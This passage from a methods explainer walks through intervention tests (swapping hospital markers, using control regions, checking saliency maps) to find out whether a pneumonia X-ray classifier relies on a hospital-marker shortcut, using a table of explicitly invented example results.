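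5. For each version, record the pneumonia logit minus the healthy logit. The difference ignores any amount that the network adds to both.
6. Repeat this for many X-rays, and compare the versions of each X-ray with one another.

The results for 200 X-rays that the network labels "pneumonia" might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Change to the X-ray | Average change in score | Predictions that switch to "healthy" |
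|---|---|---|
| Hospital B's marker | −1.8 | 46 |
| Control region | −0.2 | 3 |
| Another copy of hospital A's marker | −0.1 | 2 |

Changing the hospital on the marker lowers the score by an average of 1.6 more than changing the control region. If this difference has a standard deviation of 2.0 across the 200 X-rays, its standard error is 2.0/√200, or about 0.14. The 95% confidence interval is then roughly 1.3 to 1.9, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The second control makes it unlikely that the editing itself lowered the score.

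The next test is the reverse, putting hospital A's marker on X-rays from hospital B. If the network uses the marker as a shortcut, its score for pneumonia should rise, and some healthy patients may get the wrong label.

If swapping the marker has no effect, the map may have highlighted something the network doesn't use. But the network may also recognise the hospital from a second cue, such as the grain of the scanner's images. Either cue might then be enough, so changing only one would have little effect. Changing both together would test this.

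We can use the same X-rays to check how far to trust the map. For each one, we can divide the map's total over the marker by its total over the whole image, then compare this share with the fall in the score when the marker is swapped. If the score falls more where the share is larger, the map helps show when the network relies on the marker. If the map is just as bright over the marker on X-rays where swapping the marker changes nothing, the map is a poor guide to that reliance.

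Cues that the maps do not highlight are also worth testing, because Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations often miss unexpected cues. People who know how the hospitals collected the data can suggest candidates, such as the type of scanner, the patient's position or how a technician cropped the image.
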